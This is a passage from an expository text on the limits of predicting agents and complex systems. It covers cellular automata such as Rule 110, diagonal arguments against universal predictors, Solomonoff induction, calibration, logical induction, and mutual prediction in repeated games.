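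Rule 90 also has a shortcut for other starting rows. A cell is 1 after *t* steps if an odd number of certain starting cells are 1, and the binomial coefficients determine which ones count. Many processors can check these cells at the same time and then add the results in pairs. For *t* = 1,000, they check about a thousand cells and add the results in ten rounds.

Rule 110 is just as easy to state. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. But Matthew Cook proved that this automaton can simulate any Turing machine, given a suitable starting row. So, as with Moore's particle, no program can answer every question about what Rule 110 will ever do.

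We can infer little from that result alone about predictions with a deadline. If imitating a hundred steps of a Turing machine took 2<sup>100</sup> steps of Rule 110, the automaton's first few thousand steps might still be easy to predict. Cook (2009) recounts in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* that researchers originally assumed the imitation needed exponential time, until Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that polynomial time is enough. The number of Rule 110 steps therefore grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of steps imitated. In 2006 Neary and Woods used this to prove that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete.

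### What P-completeness is evidence for

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time polynomial in the length of the input. Predicting Rule 110 is in P, because a cell's value after *t* steps depends only on the 2*t* + 1 starting cells within distance *t*, and computing it row by row takes *t*<sup>2</sup> updates.

Many processors working together can solve some problems in P much faster than one can. Ten clerks can count a canteen's orders almost ten times as fast as one, but they are little help with a calculation in which each line depends on the previous line's result. Computer scientists call a problem efficiently parallelisable if a polynomial number of processors can solve it in a number of rounds that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's length. Predicting Rule 90 is efficiently parallelisable.

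A problem is P-complete if it belongs to P and every problem in P can be translated into it by an efficiently parallelisable method. An efficient parallel method for predicting Rule 110 would therefore provide one for every problem in P. Researchers have looked for such methods for many of these problems for decades, and most believe that some have none. This is good evidence that Rule 110 has no shortcut like Rule 90's, but it isn't proof, because nobody has shown that any problem in P lacks an efficient parallel method.

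Even a proof would leave room for smaller savings. A computer can store a table that lists, for every possible block of 3N cells, what the middle N cells will be N steps later, and then use it to advance N steps at a time. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) is therefore wrong to conclude that computing a later row of Rule 110 requires simulating each step in sequence "without shortcuts". P-completeness also concerns a method for all starting rows, and many individual rows may be easy, such as a row of zeros, which never changes.

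### Predicting a coarser description

A predictor may not need the value of every cell. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether elementary automata become simpler when viewed in less detail. They divided the row into blocks of N cells, replaced each block with a single cell using a fixed scheme that discards information, and looked for a new rule for the shorter row. For every starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then shortening the row had to give exactly the same result as shortening it first and running the new rule for one step.

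Israeli and Goldenfeld found such a description for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The sixteen exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the variants made by swapping left with right, 0 with 1, or both. The researchers did not know whether these rules resist simplification or whether the search needed more computing power.

Rule 146, for example, produces rows that look random. But if each block of three cells is replaced with a 1 when all three are 1, and with a 0 otherwise, the simplified row follows Rule 128, under which a run of 1s loses a cell at each end at every step. An observer can therefore predict when a large solid region will vanish without predicting the disorder around it. A longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, also covers Rule 184, a simple model of one-lane traffic in which a car moves forward if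 the space ahead is free. A simplified description that records only the number of cars in each pair of spaces has an exact rule of its own and still shows where the traffic jams are.

The count of 240 doesn't mean that 240 rules have a simple and informative summary. Some simplified rules are as complicated as the originals, and others are nearly empty. For Rule 110, Israeli and Goldenfeld used the fact that the pattern 01010 can appear in the starting row but never afterwards. If each block with this pattern becomes 1 and every other block becomes 0, the simplified row is all zeros after one step and remains so. They call this predictable aspect of Rule 110 trivial themselves. It was also their only example, among the elementary rules, of a simplification that led from a rule they regarded as proven irreducible to a predictable one. (By "irreducible" they meant something close to undecidable.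 Under Zwirn and Delahaye's definition, the irreducibility of Rule 110 remains unproved.)

Later authors have made more of this example than it can support. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) uses it as part of a case that science can predict complex systems at the right level of description. The paper reports that Rule 110 became "a much simpler predictable system", but nothing happens in that simpler system.

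Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik's universal automaton, which has fourteen possible values per cell, is better evidence. Its design leaves part of the rule table open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by having the cell keep its value in those cases. They found a simplified version with four values in which no cell ever changes. It shows the position of three kinds of lasting structure but leaves out the more complicated activity. So an automaton that can carry out any computation may still have features that are easy to predict and worth knowing. Whether a person or a society has such features is an empirical question that experiments on automata cannot answer.

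### Must a predictor contain a copy of the agent?

Even a predictor with unlimited time might have to reproduce the process it predicts. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, illustrate this with a cook, John Smith, who can make thousands of different breakfasts. On some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Suppose physics is deterministic and computable, and a machine scans John and his apartment in the evening and simulates them inside a locked safe. If the simulation correctly predicts the omelette, did anything in the safe correspond to John's memory of his wife?

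Krumm and Müller conjecture that a universal Turing machine reproduces the output of most other machines by some form of step-by-step simulation. They call this computational sourcehood, because the predicted process would then be the source of its behaviour even inside the predictor. Irreducibility concerns how fast a prediction can be, while sourcehood also applies to predictors that take far longer than the agent.

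Krumm and Müller did not prove the conjecture, and much of their paper shows how hard it is to state. It cannot hold for every machine, because a machine might compute an enormous prime number and then stop without printing anything, and a universal machine could recognise this program and stop at once. They therefore restricted the claim to a large and varied set of machines. They then had to define what counts as containing a simulation, and first suggested that some simple procedure must be able to read the agent's successive states from the predictor's memory.

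Two constructions count against this suggestion. The first is a machine that only counts its own steps. A reading procedure given the count can run the agent for that many steps itself, even if the procedure is limited to time proportional to the length of what it reads. By this test, the counter would contain a simulation of every machine. The second is a universal machine that simulates the agent step by step but encrypts every part of the agent's memory that is not in use. No simple procedure could read the agent's state from it, so the test would miss the simulation.

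Krumm and Müller's final version requires instead that similar states of the agent correspond to similar states of the predictor. They could not define "similar" rigorously and left the conjecture to future work.

Even if the conjecture is proved, it will apply only to machines that reproduce the complete output of every program on every input. Predicting one man's breakfast is a much smaller task. If John made the Canadian omelette on every wedding anniversary, a friend who knew the date could predict it without reproducing any of his thoughts.

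## Can a forecaster learn to predict any computable agent by watching it?

No computable forecaster can learn to predict every computable agent from a record of its past actions. A halting predictor has the agent's program, but people who predict other people usually have only a record of what they did and must infer the rule behind those actions.

The basic theorems concern an agent that makes one of two choices each day, written 1 and 0, with no input from outside. For example, a record of Dana's lunches could use 1 for lentil soup and 0 for anything else. A predictor is a program that takes the record so far and always produces a guess about the next entry. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) says that a predictor has learned a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, even if nobody can tell when it has made the last one. The predictor may take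 any finite amount of time over each guess and may watch the agent forever.

### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

For every such predictor there is a computable sequence on which all its guesses are wrong. The agent that produces this sequence runs the predictor on the record so far and then does the opposite of what the predictor guesses. This is the diagonal argument again. As with CONTRARY, keeping the guess secret doesn't help the forecaster, because the agent computes it with its own copy of the predictor.

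Suppose a predictor guesses whichever action has been more common so far, and guesses 0 in a tie. The agent that defeats it behaves as follows.

| Record so far | Predictor's guess | Agent's next action |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and a slightly different predictor learns this almost at once. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, describes a rule that guesses whichever action has more often followed the agent's latest action, and guesses 0 if neither has. On the alternating sequence it is wrong on the first and third days and never again. But another sequence defeats this rule too. It begins 1, 1, 0 and then repeats 1, 1, 0, 0 forever, which a rule that looks at the last *two* actions would soon learn. So the argument shows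 only that every predictor fails on some agent, which may differ from one predictor to the next. No computable agent defeats every predictor, since a predictor that contains the agent's program is always right about it.

Leshem proves that if an agent's actions are like independent tosses of a biased coin, no computable predictor has a lower long-run error rate than the majority rule. If Dana's choices are independent, with an 80 per cent chance of soup each day, the majority rule will be wrong about one day in five.

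A predictor that guesses at random still can't learn to predict the agent. Legg explains that the agent can calculate roughly how likely the predictor is to guess 1, then choose whichever action the predictor is less likely to guess. The predictor will then be right on at most about half the days.

The defeating agent must carry out the predictor's calculation every day, which a person could do for the majority rule but not for a large computer program. A closed agent with fixed memory eventually repeats a cycle, and a single program can learn to predict all such agents by finding the shortest opening stretch and repeating block that fit the record. The program is little help in practice if the cycle is very long. An agent that defeats this program can never settle into a cycle, so its memory must grow without limit.

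### Putnam's argument against a universal learning machine

Hilary Putnam introduced this use of the diagonal argument in 1963, as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Carnap wanted a formula for the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, describes two conditions that Putnam thought an adequate formula should meet. If the observations follow a computable pattern, the formula should eventually give the pattern's next instance a probability above 50 per cent and keep it there. The formula should also be computable, so that someone could use it. No formula meets both conditions, because an agent can calculate the formula's probabilities at each step and choose an action with a probability of at most 50 per cent. Putnam took this to show that there could be no "cleverest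 possible" learning machine.

Carnap replied that the first condition was too strict. He would consider only laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of those just before it. In one of Putnam's examples, the objects at prime-numbered positions in a row are red. Putnam had written that existing inductive methods could establish such a law, but Carnap said that no physicist would seriously consider it. Carnap's restriction would make learning easier, but it would exclude some ordinary human habits. A man who buys a cake on his daughter's birthday is following a rule about dates that doesn't depend on what he bought in the past few days.

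Putnam also thought that scientists could avoid the problem by always using the first proposed theory that fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the true theory, these scientists will eventually adopt it and keep it. Sterkenburg argues that this method has no advantage over Carnap's. If a mechanical procedure supplies the proposals, the whole method is a computable predictor and the diagonal argument applies to it. If the proposals come from outside, a formula for degrees of confirmation could use them too.

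### How complex must a good predictor be?

Legg asked whether a short program could at least learn to predict all *simple* agents. He measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given sequence on a chosen universal machine. Choosing a different universal machine changes the complexity of every sequence by at most a fixed number of bits.

He proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least *n*, less a constant that doesn't depend on *n*. For any predictor, a program consisting of the predictor and a few extra instructions can generate a sequence that the predictor fails to learn. That sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, the sequence it fails to learn must have a complexity above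 *n*, so the predictor's own complexity cannot be much below *n*.

Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly more complex than *n* is enough. It contains one number, the count of programs of up to *n* bits that print forever. Each day it runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side until that many have printed enough entries, then predicts using one whose output matches the record. No general method can calculate the number, so somebody would have to supply it.

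The theorem applies only to predictors that learn *every* sequence up to the given complexity. A simple predictor can still learn some complex agents. For example, a random string of a million bits followed by zeros forever has a complexity of about a million, but the rule "always guess 0" makes no mistakes after the string ends.

Another of Legg's results matters more for real agents. One short program learns to predict every sequence that can be computed fast enough. A sequence meets this condition if some program prints it and, from some point on, reaches the *n*th entry in fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps in total. An agent that performs a trillion steps before each action meets the condition from its 46th action onwards. To defeat Legg's program, an agent would have to keep exceeding this limit forever, which no physical agent could do.

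Legg's program is impractical as a forecaster because it tries every program up to a length equal to the number of actions it has seen. After 100 actions, it would have to run about 2<sup>101</sup> programs for 2<sup>101</sup> steps each, which would take a machine performing a billion steps a second about 10<sup>44</sup> years. The agent's program is no longer an obstacle in principle, but computing time and the length of the record still limit the prediction of a real agent.

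According to Legg's last theorem, every consistent formal system of mathematics has a complexity limit, which he estimated at around 1,000. The system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to a complexity above this limit. Legg concluded that mathematics cannot be used to discover extremely powerful predictors. This conclusion is too strong if "powerful" has its ordinary meaning, because his result about fast sequences proves that a particular predictor learns sequences of every complexity.

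### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed combining all computable forecasting methods instead of choosing one. Each method starts with a positive weight, and the weights add up to no more than 1. Every day the combined forecast is the weighted average of the methods' forecasts. The forecaster then multiplies each weight by the probability that the method gave to what actually happened, and rescales the weights.

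Suppose there are only two methods, with equal weights. One gives Dana a 90 per cent chance of ordering soup and the other gives her 50 per cent, so the combined forecast is 70 per cent. If she orders soup, the weights become about 64 and 36 per cent, and the next combined forecast is about 76 per cent.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short proof that this scheme never does much worse than any method included in it. The loss on a forecast is −log<sub>2</sub> *p*, where *p* is the probability given to what happened, so a forecast of 50 per cent costs one bit and a correct forecast made with certainty costs nothing. Let μ<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) be the probability that method *i* gives to a whole record *x*, and let *w*<sub>*i*</sub> be its starting weight. The combination gives *x* the probability

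ξ(*x*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>μ<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + *w*<sub>2</sub>μ<sub>2</sub>(*x*) + … ≥ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>μ<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*).

Taking logarithms shows that the combination's total loss is at most −log<sub>2</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub> bits greater than that of method *i*. For a method with a starting weight of 1/1,024, the difference is at most ten bits. This bound holds for every record, however long. If the agent acts at random according to computable probabilities, the combined forecasts also converge to those probabilities with probability one.

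This combination cannot be computable. If it were, Putnam's argument could be used to construct a computable agent that the combination never learned to predict. The practical difficulty is that nobody can list exactly the programs that always produce a forecast, because that would require recognising the programs that get stuck.

The mathematician Leonid Levin gave the theory its modern form by allowing programs that may get stuck. A computer can then approximate the probability of a record from below, by running all programs for longer and longer and adding up the weights of those that have printed it so far. But a forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities, and the ratio can rise or fall as the computation goes on. The approximations approach the right forecast, but the forecaster can never tell how close they are. The forecaster has to stop at some point, and Sterkenburg points out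 that any computable rule for when to stop produces a computable predictor, which some agent defeats.

Even the ideal version depends on the choice of universal machine, which determines the starting weights. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a different choice changes the bound on prediction errors only by a constant. That constant can be enormous. According to Sterkenburg, for any given record, two universal machines can assign it probabilities that differ by an arbitrarily large factor. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that supporters must either find a principled way to choose the machine or accept that the method depends on an arbitrary choice. It also argues that computable approximations don't avoid this dilemma, because none has the same long-run behaviour.

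Supporters also sometimes overstate the theory's scope. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the Church-Turing thesis implies that computable probabilities cover "essentially any conceivable natural environment". The thesis concerns only what mechanical procedures can calculate, so this claim is close to the mistake that Copeland called the Church-Turing fallacy.

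### Competing with a limited class of forecasters

Leshem gives a computable forecaster the more modest aim of doing about as well in the long run as the best forecaster in some class. The loss here is the probability the forecast gave to the wrong outcome, so a 70 per cent forecast for an action has a loss of 0.3 if the agent takes it and 0.7 if not.

If the class contains all computable predictors, even this aim is impossible. For every computable forecaster, Leshem constructs a computable sequence on which its total loss after *N* days is at least *N*/3, while another computable predictor makes no mistakes at all. (The figure is a third instead of a half because the agent can calculate the forecaster's probabilities only approximately, and Leshem allows for an error of one sixth.)

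The aim becomes achievable for primitive-recursive forecasters. These are, roughly, programs in which the number of times each loop will run is fixed before the loop begins. They always finish, and a computer can list them all without solving the halting problem. The class is still very large, and includes the majority rule, the rule based on the latest action and every forecaster with a fixed finite memory.

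Leshem's computable "superpredictor" numbers these forecasters 0, 1, 2 and so on, and admits forecaster *e* after 2<sup>*e*</sup> − 1 days. It averages the forecasts of those admitted so far, with weights that shrink exponentially as a forecaster's losses accumulate. After *N* days its total loss exceeds that of forecaster *e* by at most

2<sup>*e*</sup> + *C*√*N* (1 + log(*e* + 2)),

where *C* is a constant. Divided by *N*, this excess shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the superpredictor's average loss is no worse than that of any forecaster on the list. The superpredictor cannot itself be primitive recursive. If it were, the agent that ran it and did the opposite would be primitive recursive too, and a forecaster on the list would predict that agent perfectly.

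The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. Forecaster number 60 joins only after more than 10<sup>18</sup> days, so a usable version would need a shorter list with the most plausible forecasters near the top. Leshem notes that the same construction works for narrower classes, such as programs with a fixed time limit. The guarantee is also relative to the forecasters in the class, so if they all do badly on some agent, the superpredictor may do badly too. But Leshem proves a stronger guarantee for random processes whose statistics are computable, stay the same over time, and can be learned from a single long record. For these, the superpredictor reaches the lowest long-run error rate that any computable forecaster can achieve.

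### Calibrated forecasts

A forecaster can meet a weaker standard, calibration, on every sequence, computable or not. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The statistician Philip Dawid showed in 1982 that forecasters who update their probabilities consistently must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run.

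They may nevertheless be wrong. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no such forecaster is calibrated on every sequence. In his proof, the true chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. For example, it may be 80 per cent when the forecast is 30 per cent. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) credits Dawid with a different proof. In the simplest example, it rains on every day when the forecast is below 50 per cent and on no other day.

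Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can become as close to calibrated as desired, whatever the sequence of outcomes. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) explain in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that this holds even if an opponent chooses the outcomes and sees everything the forecaster does except the random choice. The guarantee fails if the opponent sees that choice too.

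A simple method shows why randomness helps. Suppose the forecaster uses only the values 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent. For each value, the forecaster looks at the days so far when it forecast that value, and calculates an error, which is the number of those days that were rainy minus the number the forecasts implied. The error at 0 per cent can't be negative and the error at 100 per cent can't be positive. So either some value has an error of zero, and the forecaster uses it, or the error is positive at one value and negative at the next one up.

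Suppose the errors are +3 at 40 per cent and −2 at 50 per cent. The forecaster announces 40 per cent with probability 2/5 and 50 per cent with probability 3/5. Rain would make the first error larger and the second smaller, and a dry day would do the opposite. With these odds the expected harm and benefit almost cancel, so an opponent who must fix the weather before the random choice gains little from choosing either rain or a dry day. Spacing the possible forecasts more closely makes the remaining error smaller.

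Researchers are still studying how fast the error can shrink, most recently in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T<sup>2/3</sup>* (2026). *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* points out that the guarantee also holds if the events are an opponent's moves, though what happens when several learners predict one another is a separate question.

Randomness helps a forecaster achieve calibration but not predict the agents in Legg's and Leshem's proofs, because calibration is a weaker requirement than prediction. A forecaster who says 50 per cent every day about an agent that alternates between 1 and 0 is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing about the pattern. Foster and Hart (2022) use this sequence in *Calibeating* to explain why calibration is a poor test of expertise. They recommend the Brier score, which is the average squared difference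 between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower scores are better. The score is the sum of two parts. The first measures how far each forecast is from how often the event happened on the days with that forecast, and the second measures how much the outcomes varied among those days.

| Forecasts for the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … | Calibration error | Variation among days with the same forecast | Brier score |
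|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 100%, 0%, … | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75%, 25%, 75%, 25%, … | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, … | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who alternates between 75 and 25 per cent is badly calibrated but much more useful than the one who always says 50 per cent. The mistake is also easy to correct. Foster and Hart prove that replacing each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier days with the same forecast removes the error due to poor calibration in the long run, on any sequence. On the alternating sequence, this would soon turn 75 per cent into 100 per cent, but it would not improve the forecasts of the forecaster who always says 50 per cent. Any record of human forecasters that reports only their calibration leaves out this difference.

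### Learning about a program that is too slow to run

A forecaster may have an agent's program without having time to run it. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) constructed an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all statements in a formal language, including statements about what programs will output. It revises these probabilities day by day as a slow procedure proves theorems.

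Logical induction defines good probabilities using an imaginary market. The probability of a statement is the price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A logical inductor is a method of setting prices from which no polynomial-time trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose a program only ever outputs even numbers, but the price of "its output on input *n* is odd" stays at 30 cents for one *n* after another. A trader could keep selling these shares and never have to pay out, so the prices must fall, even for inputs on which nobody has yet had time to run the program.

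Garrabrant and colleagues proved that their computable algorithm meets this standard. Its prices therefore come to follow any pattern of true and false statements that a polynomial-time program can write out. Where no fast method finds a pattern, the prices approach the frequency with which the statements are true. For example, the price of "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents if the late digits are hard to predict.

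The diagonal argument still applies to the algorithm. A programmer can write a statement that is true exactly when the algorithm's price for it on a given day is below 50 cents. With one such statement for each day, the prices approach 50 cents. An agent that ran the algorithm and did the opposite of what it predicted would get the same forecast, which is no better than a coin toss.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing time inefficiently, and its guarantees either apply only in the limit or come with poor bounds on how long learning takes. They therefore do not ensure that the probability it assigns to a statement about a particular program will be accurate by the time someone needs it.

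## Can agents who reason about each other predict each other?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern used a chase from a Sherlock Holmes story to show what can go wrong when two people try to predict each other. Holmes takes a train from London to Dover to board a ship to the Continent. His enemy Professor Moriarty sees him leave and follows in a special train. The only stop on the way is Canterbury, and each man has to choose where to get off without knowing the other's choice. If Holmes expects Moriarty to go on to Dover, he should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work this out and stop there too, in which case Holmes should stay on the train, and Moriarty can work that out as well. Morgenstern concluded that only an arbitrary decision could end this chain of guesses. MacIntyre later used a similar regress in his case against a predictive social science.

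### Matching pennies

Matching pennies has the same structure with simpler stakes. Two players, A and B, each turn a penny to heads or tails without seeing the other's. If the faces match, B pays A a dollar, and if they differ, A pays B a dollar. In each of the four outcomes, the loser would have won by choosing the other face. So if neither player chooses at random, they cannot both predict each other correctly and both act on their predictions.

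A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. Matching pennies has exactly one, in which both players choose heads and tails with equal probability. If A plays heads 60 per cent of the time, B can play tails every time and win 20 cents a round on average. If A tosses a fair coin instead, B breaks even on average, whatever B plays.

Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann solved the train chase in the same way in 1944. They gave Moriarty 100 points if he catches Holmes, −50 if Holmes escapes to the Continent, and 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover. In equilibrium, Moriarty goes to Dover and Holmes gets off at Canterbury, each with a probability of 60 per cent. Moriarty then catches Holmes 48 per cent of the time.

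In matching pennies, two players in equilibrium can know each other's probabilities exactly and still guess the wrong side of the coin in half of all rounds. Researchers who study mutual prediction therefore usually ask only whether players can predict each other's probabilities.

### Players who know each other's programs

Suppose that A and B are Turing machines, and each has the other's program and unlimited time. A can try to predict B by running B's program, but if B's program begins by running A's, each run starts another and neither machine ever makes a choice. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that a device that solved the halting problem for ordinary programs would not help, because machines that consulted it would no longer be ordinary programs, and it could not in general predict them.

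In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), the economist Ken Binmore imagined machines that exchange their programs before a game. He wrote that a universal machine can predict any other machine from that machine's program, but cannot do so perfectly "and simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

His conclusion applies to a player that has to predict every possible opponent. An observer outside the game can run both programs and see what they choose, if they choose anything. Mutual prediction does not always lead to a contradiction either. If two drivers meet in a narrow lane, each can correctly predict that the other will keep left and therefore do the same.

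### Learning with a grain of truth

Players who meet repeatedly can try to learn each other's strategies from experience. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players will succeed under certain conditions. The players repeat the same game forever, see every move and know their own payoffs. Each starts with a belief that assigns probabilities to the strategies the others might follow over the whole series of games, and revises it as play goes on. Each chooses the strategy that maximises expected payoff according to this belief, giving less weight to later payoffs.

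The crucial condition is that the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning they give positive probability, however small, to what the other players really do. The players' forecasts then converge to the true probabilities, and play eventually comes as close as desired to a Nash equilibrium. The reason is the same as for Solomonoff's combination of forecasters, where a method's starting weight limits how much worse the combination can do than that method. The players learn only about situations that arise, so they may remain wrong about how an opponent would have responded to a move that nobody made.

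*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the condition with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player thinks the other will cooperate until some unknown day, which may never come, or until somebody defects, and will then defect forever. The best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect forever. This is one of the strategies the players considered possible, so both beliefs contain a grain of truth. The players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

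This agreement between beliefs and behaviour can easily fail. If the players also consider tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, a player can do better by offering cooperation again after both have defected. None of the strategies the players consider does this, so the other player had ruled out such an offer.

### Why caution is not enough

The diagonal argument shows that no belief can cover every possible strategy, so players cannot guarantee a grain of truth simply by ruling little out. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, therefore asked whether beliefs could cover a reasonable selection of strategies, which he called conventional. These might be, for example, all the strategies that depend only on the last ten rounds, or all those that a program can carry out.

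Nachbar wanted beliefs with two properties. Both players should learn to predict each other whenever both follow conventional strategies, and each player should have a conventional strategy that is a best response to his own belief. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would then apply. He proved that no beliefs have both properties if the selection is neutral, meaning roughly that it

- doesn't depend on the payoffs;
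- treats both players and all actions alike;
- includes trivial variants of every strategy in it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped;
- doesn't shrink when a player gets more actions to choose from; and
- includes, for every random strategy, a deterministic one that makes only choices the random one might have made.

The theorem applies to matching pennies no matter how much the players care about the future. It also applies to every game in which no strategy is always at least as good as the alternatives, if the players are impatient enough.

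The proof is easiest to follow for matching pennies. Suppose A has a deterministic conventional strategy. B could use the same rule to work out A's next move and then play the opposite face. This is a trivial variant of A's strategy, so it is conventional for B. Against it A would lose every round, although A could break even on average by tossing a coin. So if A's strategy is a best response to A's belief, A must be so convinced that B will not play this way that even an endless series of losses would not teach A to predict B. This contradicts the first property. Random strategies don't avoid the problem, because if a random strategy is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy it might produce.

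Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, give an example of beliefs that fail. Each player in matching pennies thinks the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and cares only about the current round. Suppose A at first thinks B is slightly more likely to play heads, and B at first thinks A is slightly more likely to play tails. In each round, A plays whichever face B seems more likely to play, while B plays the opposite of whichever face A seems more likely to play. For suitable starting beliefs, the first ten rounds go as follows.

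| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plays | H | H | H | T | T | T | T | T | T | T |
| B plays | H | T | T | T | T | T | H | H | H | H |

Each player assumes that the other is tossing a coin, though neither ever does. In the long run each face comes up half the time, so each player's forecast approaches 50 per cent, even though the opponent's choice in every round is deterministic. Foster and Young point out that an observer can find regularities even when the players fail to predict each other. The long-run frequencies match those of the Nash equilibrium, and an observer who knew the players' rule and starting beliefs could predict every move.

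Here the best response is more complicated than the strategies the players expect from each other, because it depends on the whole record. This remains true if they expect more complicated strategies. Nachbar showed that if the conventional strategies are those below some ordinary limit on complexity, and the players' beliefs let them learn to predict these strategies, the best response exceeds the limit. Raising the limit to everything a Turing machine can do doesn't solve the problem. Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, concluded that players who are Turing machines cannot always find best responses to one another.

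Players who begin in a Nash equilibrium, and believe that they are in one, predict each other correctly. Nachbar's theorem shows that caution alone cannot bring this about, so the players' beliefs must be partly coordinated before the first round. He did not claim that real players are likely to fail to predict each other.

### Payoffs that only the player knows

Foster and Young's own theorem assumes slight uncertainty about payoffs but puts no restriction on the players' initial beliefs or on how they learn. In their example, players of matching pennies win prizes such as ice creams and milkshakes instead of dollars, and only the player who receives a prize knows exactly how much it is worth to him.

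Suppose that for A a match on heads is worth 1.03 dollars, a match on tails 0.98 dollars, and a mismatch −1 dollar. Let *q* be A's forecast of the probability that B will play heads. Heads and tails are equally good for A only if

1.03*q* − (1 − *q*) = 0.98(1 − *q*) − *q*,

which gives *q* = 198/401, or about 49.4 per cent. If A's forecast is even slightly higher, A plays heads for certain, and if it is slightly lower, A plays tails for certain.

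For players who care only about the current round, the argument then goes as follows.

1. Suppose that both players' forecasts are nearly correct on some day. If A is certain to play heads, B expects this and plays tails for certain. But then A expects tails and plays tails, which contradicts the assumption that A plays heads. The same happens with any other definite choice, so at least one player must be choosing at random.
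2. A rational player chooses at random only if both faces are equally good, which requires a forecast of exactly the critical value.
3. The forecast depends on the player's initial beliefs and the record of play. After ten days there are 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, possible records, so there are at most that many possible forecasts.
4. The prizes' values come from a continuous range. The probability that they make the critical value exactly equal to one of these forecasts is zero, just as a dart thrown at a line has no chance of hitting one of a million points chosen in advance. The same is true on every other day.
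5. So neither player ever chooses at random, and every day at least one of them makes a bad forecast.

The argument is harder to make for patient players, because they might follow predictable patterns by responding to each other's earlier moves. Foster and Young show that this cannot happen if both players forecast well. Either player can roughly break even by tossing a coin, and one player's gains are almost exactly the other's losses, so neither can expect to win much. But if A were clearly more likely to play one face, B would foresee it and expect to win. Both players must therefore choose at random for many rounds in a row, and once again, the payoffs that would make them willing to do this have probability zero.

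The theorem makes the following assumptions.

- Before the small changes to the payoffs, the game has two players, finitely many actions, and payoffs that add up to zero. In every equilibrium of this game, both players use all their actions with positive probability.
- Chance changes each payoff once, before the first round, by a small independent amount from a continuous range. The players know how likely the various changes are, but each sees only his own payoffs.
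- The players repeat the game forever and see every move. They may discount the future at any rate.
- They forecast each other only from past moves, and their forecasts don't depend on the actual payoffs.
- They always choose the better action, even if the difference is minute.

Under these assumptions, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of the forecasts does not shrink to zero. According to the abstract of the manuscript of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, the bad forecasts occur in "almost every time period". The published abstract has the weaker "a positive fraction of the time", which fits this definition better.

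The last assumption is the least realistic. In the dollar version of the game, a player who gives heads a 50.1 per cent chance but chooses by tossing a coin loses, on average, a fifth of a cent compared with the best choice. People may not notice such small differences, and if they choose more or less at random when the options are nearly equal, the argument no longer applies.

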